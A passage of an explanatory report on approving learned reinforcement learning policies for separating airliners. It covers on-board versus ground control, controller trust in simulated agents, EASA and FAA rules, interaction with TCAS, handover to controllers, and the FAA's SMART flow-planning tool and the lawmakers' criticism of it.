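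Mallard's airspace makes ensured separation easier to achieve. Each route has a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so the two lanes are 7 nautical miles apart. Aircraft navigate to within 1 nautical mile of their lane, which leaves at least 5 nautical miles between two aircraft flying in opposite lanes even if the radio fails. Controllers who reviewed the logic said it broadly matched their own reasoning, and Mallard resolved the conflicts in early tests on a few training exercises. It has not yet taken the full exam.

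A learned policy could propose instructions that are then accepted or rejected based on such a simulation, but running the simulation would cancel the saving in computing. On the earlier assumption of 100 operations for each second of flight, simulating 30 aircraft for 15 minutes takes 2.7 million operations. Testing four combinations of wind and delay would take almost 11 million, compared with an estimated 6.3 million for a search over 50 paths. A search held to the same standard would also take longer, and a modern computer could handle either amount easily.

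### Does on-board control need a different standard?

Brittain and Wei could reply that ensured separation is a rule for human controllers, who need it because a radio message may not get through and because each controller handles many aircraft. A network on board has no radio link between its decision and the aircraft's controls, is never diverted to another conflict, and can correct an error 12 seconds later. Most of the action-stacking paper's reasons for keeping instructions few, such as a crowded frequency and the controller's workload, would also matter less. The pilots' workload would remain a concern unless the autopilot carried out the advice.

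This reply is partly convincing, but on-board computers can also fail, and a single fault in satellite positioning can give both aircraft wrong positions at once. If B's computer stopped after its first advisory, A's copy of the policy would have to handle an aircraft that no longer responds, and Brittain and Wei did not train or test for that.

A standard for on-board control could instead set a minimum time for which the aircraft must stay separated if the advice stops, so that a crew or controller can step in. If B received only three of its four advisories, it would have almost five minutes before losing separation from A, which is ample time for a climb. The aircraft following 6 nautical miles behind a slowing B would have only 85 seconds. A three-minute standard would allow the first situation and forbid the second. It would also require someone to be watching and ready to act, which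 reduces the benefit of automation.

On-board control can also come much closer to the controllers' standard than the 2019 policy does. Modified voltage potential gives an aircraft the whole turn and speed change at once, so if its computer fails after the manoeuvre, the predicted paths are already free of conflict. A learned policy that chose complete manoeuvres could do the same.

### What controllers thought of the agents

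Working controllers might not trust an agent even if it passed an exam. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud as they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision, and Falcon's display also showed its plans.

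The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a risk to the one ahead, although it was catching up by only 12 knots and would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. In another, they could not see why Hawk kept an aircraft on headings when it could have returned to its own navigation, and one controller called this "over controlling". They got more information from Falcon's plans but found the plans a lot to take in. They also lost trust when an agent repeated a lapse, such as failing to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust an agent even if its behaviour is safe and easy to understand. These findings are preliminary, and the paper does not give the number of controllers.

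Controllers would probably accept D2MAV-A less readily. It has no plan to show them, and its frequent small speed changes would look even more like over-controlling. Its attention weights could be used to mark the aircraft that most influenced a decision, but a controller might not consider those aircraft relevant.

### The live trial planned for 2026

Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that Project Bluebird planned a "shadow" trial for 2026. An agent would receive live data from the London centre and send its instructions only to digital copies of the aircraft. Researchers would then compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. In an earlier trial on historical traffic, an agent ran the sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while controllers ran the sector above it and commented on the agent's performance. The Turing Institute called the results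 "promising".

There appears to be no published report that the live trial has taken place. It was still an aim in January 2026, when *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) described the ability to handle live data as in development. In the same month, Pepper and colleagues wrote that a live feed was already available, so the delay may have been in connecting it to the rest of the system. The controllers in Procter and colleagues' study, published in November, were still watching simulated exercises.

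A shadow trial would test an agent on real traffic with a real wind forecast. But once the agent gives an instruction that differs from the controller's, the digital aircraft leaves the real one's path, and from then on the twin has to simulate how the aircraft would have responded.

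## What stands between these policies and real traffic?

No regulator appears to have approved a learned policy to separate airliners. European and American authorities are still deciding how to approve machine learning in aviation, and they have started with kinds of learning other than the one Brittain and Wei used. A separation policy would also need reliable position data from every aircraft, a clear rule about who is responsible for its mistakes, and a way to hand over control when it fails. The FAA began using an AI tool in air traffic management in September 2026, but it plans traffic flow and does not separate aircraft.

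### Rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that share the work with a person who can still step in (Level 2), but not systems that act largely on their own (Level 3). It deals with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without such answers. EASA left reinforcement learning for later.

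In November 2025 EASA followed this with its first formal rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular fields of aviation.

The level of Brittain and Wei's policy would depend on how an airline used it. If the crew considered each advisory before following it, the policy might count as Level 1. But it issues an advisory every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, and no crew could consider them all. If the autopilot carried out the advisories unchecked, the policy would be at Level 3, which the guidance does not cover.

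The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) sets out planned work, not requirements that a supplier could meet. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Brittain and Wei's network is learned, which makes it much easier to test. The FAA also favours introducing AI gradually, starting where a failure would do little harm, so a policy that separates airliners would come late.

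The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing machine-learned aviation products. Regulators could accept compliance with it as evidence of safety. It was still a draft in late 2025, with the first edition limited to supervised learning completed before a product enters service.

A supplier with excellent test results would therefore still have to negotiate its own terms with the regulator. One way to narrow the gap is to use a slow search to solve many example conflicts, then train a network to reproduce the answers, much as researchers compressed the ACAS Xu table. Because this is supervised learning, it would fit the draft standard better.

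### The hardest requirements

Developers of conventional safety-critical software must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the 166,000 weights of D2MAV-A, because no single weight implements the separation requirement. The best substitute is to trace the requirement to the reward, the simulator and the tests. The 2019 system would fail this check, since its reward penalises distances below 3 nautical miles and the usual minimum is 5. A record of the tracing should also show whether the 0.05 in the 2020 reward, probably a misprint, was meant to be 0.005.

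EASA also expects developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate, called the operational design domain, and to monitor whether the system stays within them. For a separation policy, it is easy to set limits on things such as aircraft types, wind strength and the number of aircraft in the sector, but much harder to set limits on how the traffic is arranged. Thirty aircraft can meet all the simpler limits and still form a pattern that was absent from training. Guo and colleagues' policy failed to separate 7 to 13% of aircraft on new route layouts even in light traffic, so the layout would have to be one of the limits, and a new route could require a new approval.

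Learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that the training was sound, is probably the hardest requirement. For supervised learning, a developer can show that the examples cover the operating range and that the network performs well on examples held back from training. A reinforcement learner generates its own examples instead of using a fixed set, and it visits some situations less often as its policy improves. The developer would have to show that the simulator was accurate, that training covered rare encounters well enough, and that another training run would not produce a much worse policy.

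Explaining the policy's decisions may be easier, at least if it has a runtime check. The check can display the predicted passing distance and the backup manoeuvre, from which a controller can learn more about the danger than from the network's weights. The check also lets a supplier base much of the safety case on conventional software.

Pepper and colleagues argue that no amount of automated testing would be enough, because neither formal proofs nor large sets of generated scenarios can capture the situational judgements of trained controllers. They say qualified controllers must also examine the system in realistic conditions. They want a full safety evaluation to include radio failures and aircraft that stray into the airspace, neither of which Brittain and Wei tested.

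### Position data and mixed equipment

A policy on board an aircraft depends on broadcasts that other aircraft send through a system called ADS-B. The United States has required aircraft to send these broadcasts in most controlled airspace since January 2020. The rule doesn't require aircraft to receive them, so an airline might have to fit new equipment before its aircraft could use the data.

The broadcasts also lack some of the inputs the 2019 network needs. They give an aircraft's identity, position, altitude and velocity, but not its full route. B could not tell from them that A was on route 1, or how far A still had to fly before leaving the sector. B would have to get A's flight plan from the ground, or use a network that does not need route labels, like Aziz and Wei's.

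A policy run from a control centre could use much more surveillance data than one on board would usually have. The London tracking system that Pepper and colleagues describe uses radar, aircraft broadcasts and multilateration, which locates an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches several ground stations. Multilateration does not rely on the position that the aircraft reports, so it can expose a false one. Primary radar detects reflections from the airframe, so it can find an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

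Airlines would also take many years to fit the equipment. If half of all aircraft carried the policy and conflicts occurred between random pairs, both aircraft would have it in 25% of conflicts, one in 50%, and neither in 25%. Even with 90% equipped, 19% of conflicts would involve at least one aircraft without it. Throughout the transition, controllers would have to handle some conflicts themselves and keep track of which ones the aircraft were handling. A policy run from the ground avoids most of this, because the control centre can send the policy's advice to any aircraft with a radio.

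### Who is responsible

The controller is responsible for separation in en-route airspace, and the captain for the safety of the flight. This division of responsibility would no longer work if each aircraft chose its own manoeuvres. Suppose aircraft A and B belong to different airlines and carry policies from different suppliers. Both slow down and they lose separation, even though each policy did what it had learned to do and neither crew disobeyed an instruction.

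Blaming the crews would be unfair unless they could have recognised the bad advice in time to reject it. Each supplier could show that its policy worked with copies of itself. The regulator that approved both policies for the same airspace would then bear some of the responsibility, since nobody else could have tested them together.

A written priority rule would make fault easier to establish. If an aircraft had to give way and did not, investigators would know to examine its decision. To reproduce that decision, they would need a record of each network's inputs, its exact version and, if it chooses actions at random, the random numbers it used.

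Running the policy on the ground keeps responsibility with the air traffic control provider. This is a strong practical reason to run it there, though doing so gives up the independence that attracted Hoekstra to on-board separation.

### Working alongside collision avoidance

Two systems can be less safe than one if they give conflicting instructions. In July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The Tupolev's crew had followed the controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb, while the Boeing was descending as its own TCAS had instructed. A separation policy would have to give way to TCAS, as a controller's instructions do now. Its network would also need training with aircraft that suddenly climb or descend on a TCAS instruction, which the 2019 and 2020 simulations did not include.

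The two systems also measure danger differently. TCAS divides the distance between two aircraft by the rate at which they are closing. At cruising levels it warns the crew when the result falls to about 48 seconds, and may issue an instruction at about 35. Consider two aircraft at the same level that fly towards each other at 450 knots on parallel tracks:

| Distance between the tracks | Lowest time TCAS would calculate |
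|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles | 40 seconds |
| 3 nautical miles | 24 seconds |

A legal pass at 5 nautical miles could set off a TCAS warning. At 3 nautical miles, the limit in Brittain and Wei's reward, the time TCAS calculates is short enough to trigger an instruction, although a filter should suppress it when the predicted miss is wide. A policy that routinely passed aircraft at these distances would produce many warnings, and crews might take them less seriously over time.

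A supplier also cannot count on TCAS to make up for a weak policy, because ICAO's procedures require air traffic services to separate aircraft as if none of them carried collision avoidance equipment. Chen and colleagues made an allowance for such equipment for air taxis, but a policy for airliners would have to be safe enough without that allowance.

### Handing the problem to a controller

In the 2019 and 2020 papers, the fallback is a human controller, whom the system would alert when the aircraft could not achieve separation. The networks can issue only speed advisories, so another component would have to raise the alert, and the time the controller had would depend on what triggered it. The table shows that time for each trigger if the policy fails and A and B both hold 450 knots.

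| Trigger for the alert | Time left before A and B are within 5 nautical miles |
|---|---|
| Slowing B by 60 knots would no longer be enough | 204 seconds |
| A short-term alert predicts a loss of separation two minutes ahead | 120 seconds |
| A and B come within 10 nautical miles, where the reward's penalty begins | 30 seconds |
| A and B lose separation | 0 seconds |

Suppose the controller decides to have B climb 1,000 feet. Giving the instruction and hearing the crew repeat it might take 10 seconds, the crew might take another 20 to begin, and the climb takes 60 at 1,000 feet a minute, for a total of 90 seconds. The earliest alert would leave the controller 114 seconds to notice it, understand the encounter and check that the level above is free, while the two-minute alert would leave 30. At 10 nautical miles, it is too late for the climb to preserve separation. If B were heavy and could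 climb at only 500 feet a minute, the earliest alert would leave 54 seconds.

Almost two minutes would be ample for a controller who had been directing the traffic all along, but might not be for one who had only been watching. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that detected conflicts in simulated free flight. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was unreliable, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. A policy that chose the manoeuvres as well as detecting conflicts would leave the controller even less involved.

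The alerts might also be rare. Brittain and Wei's policy lost separation in one of 200 episodes at the intersections, or roughly once in 170 hours of traffic. A person monitoring such a sector for 1,000 hours a year would have to intervene about six times. Their attention and skill would fade between events, and six a year is still far too many when an intervention might not work.

Dense traffic makes it harder for controllers to take over when a learned policy fails. At three times a sector's normal traffic, well beyond the level at which controllers in Hoekstra's simulator gave up, nobody could take over the whole sector. An airspace authority could limit traffic to what a controller can manage, but it would then lose most of the extra capacity.

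The fallback therefore works only for isolated conflicts, in moderate traffic, with several minutes' notice. To give that much notice, software has to predict the aircraft's paths and establish that speed changes will not keep them apart, which is the forward calculation the policy was supposed to avoid. With less notice, an automatic backup manoeuvre is a better choice than handing the conflict to a controller who is not expecting it.

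### What the FAA's SMART tool decides

In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence, an American software company, a contract to build SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). Shepardson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. SMART is part of a larger system for the FAA's national command centre, which balances demand for airspace against its capacity.

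The FAA started using SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September. The tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find likely congestion hours or days ahead (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). It then recommends changes to schedules and routes, such as having a flight leave later or go round the other side of a storm.

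Several people consider a recommendation from the FAA's SMART AI system before it affects a flight. A team near Washington sends it to the command centre, which passes it to controllers around the country (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). Ortutay and Funk also say SMART could improve planning around storms. The FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through safely.

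The conflicts that SMART is meant to identify are conflicts over capacity, such as too many aircraft due at one airport in the same quarter of an hour, not predicted losses of separation. The FAA's announcement of the contract, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes software that will "identify potential conflicts before they occur", which could be misread as separating aircraft. But in the same announcement the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, speaks of thousands of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays, and the FAA describes coordinating flights before they depart.

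SMART therefore plans traffic flow. It belongs to the first layer of protection, before tactical separation. The difference is clear from the crossing pair:

| | SMART | A separation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical decision | Delay B's departure because the sector will be full | Slow B by 48 knots because it will pass too close to A |
| When | Hours or days ahead | Minutes ahead, repeated every 12 seconds |
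| Who acts on it | FAA staff, if they agree | The crew or the autopilot |
| Likely result of an error | Delay, or too much traffic in a sector | Loss of separation |

E&E News's *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that two of the companies then involved in SMART said it would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions. The Department of Transportation has also said that the tool does not actively manage aircraft in the sky. SMART's arrival is therefore not evidence that regulators are ready to let AI separate aircraft.

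### What critics and officials said about SMART

Critics objected mainly that they knew little about the testing. In a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART, saying they had seen no safety evaluation. They had heard that some front-line staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendations, especially when overworked. They asked whether controllers could override a recommendation that their local managers had already accepted.

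Don Beyer of Virginia was one of those who signed. A week earlier, he had said that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Other House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine the software and said it might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. How far that worry applies depends on the kind of model. Shepardson describes SMART as using predictive analytics, and the lawmakers were still asking which AI models it contained.

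Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, said the AI does the computation and the human operator makes the decision. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, accepted that such a tool could be useful but wanted a way to verify its output before anyone put much trust in it.

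The FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation around Washington would come first, but only 50 days had passed. By then, according to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That averages fewer than four flights a day, and the time and fuel savings measure efficiency rather than safety.

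Three days later a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, saying it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive proof that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that they also asked about possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the expansion, and wanted an answer by 30 November.

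SMART does not separate aircraft, as the officials say, but a flow tool can still affect safety. If it underestimated the traffic bound for a sector, the controller there would have more aircraft to separate and less time for each. That risk is a reason to publish the tests, though it is less direct than the risk from a policy that chose the manoeuvres.

A learned separation policy would face stricter versions of the same questions. The lawmakers pointed to a White House memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Federal agencies must test such AI before use, have its effects independently reviewed and train its operators. It is debatable whether this rule covers SMART, which only advises planners. The rule would almost certainly cover a policy that the FAA itself used to separate aircraft. A policy that an airline carried on board would instead have to go through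 aircraft certification, which does not yet have rules for reinforcement learning.
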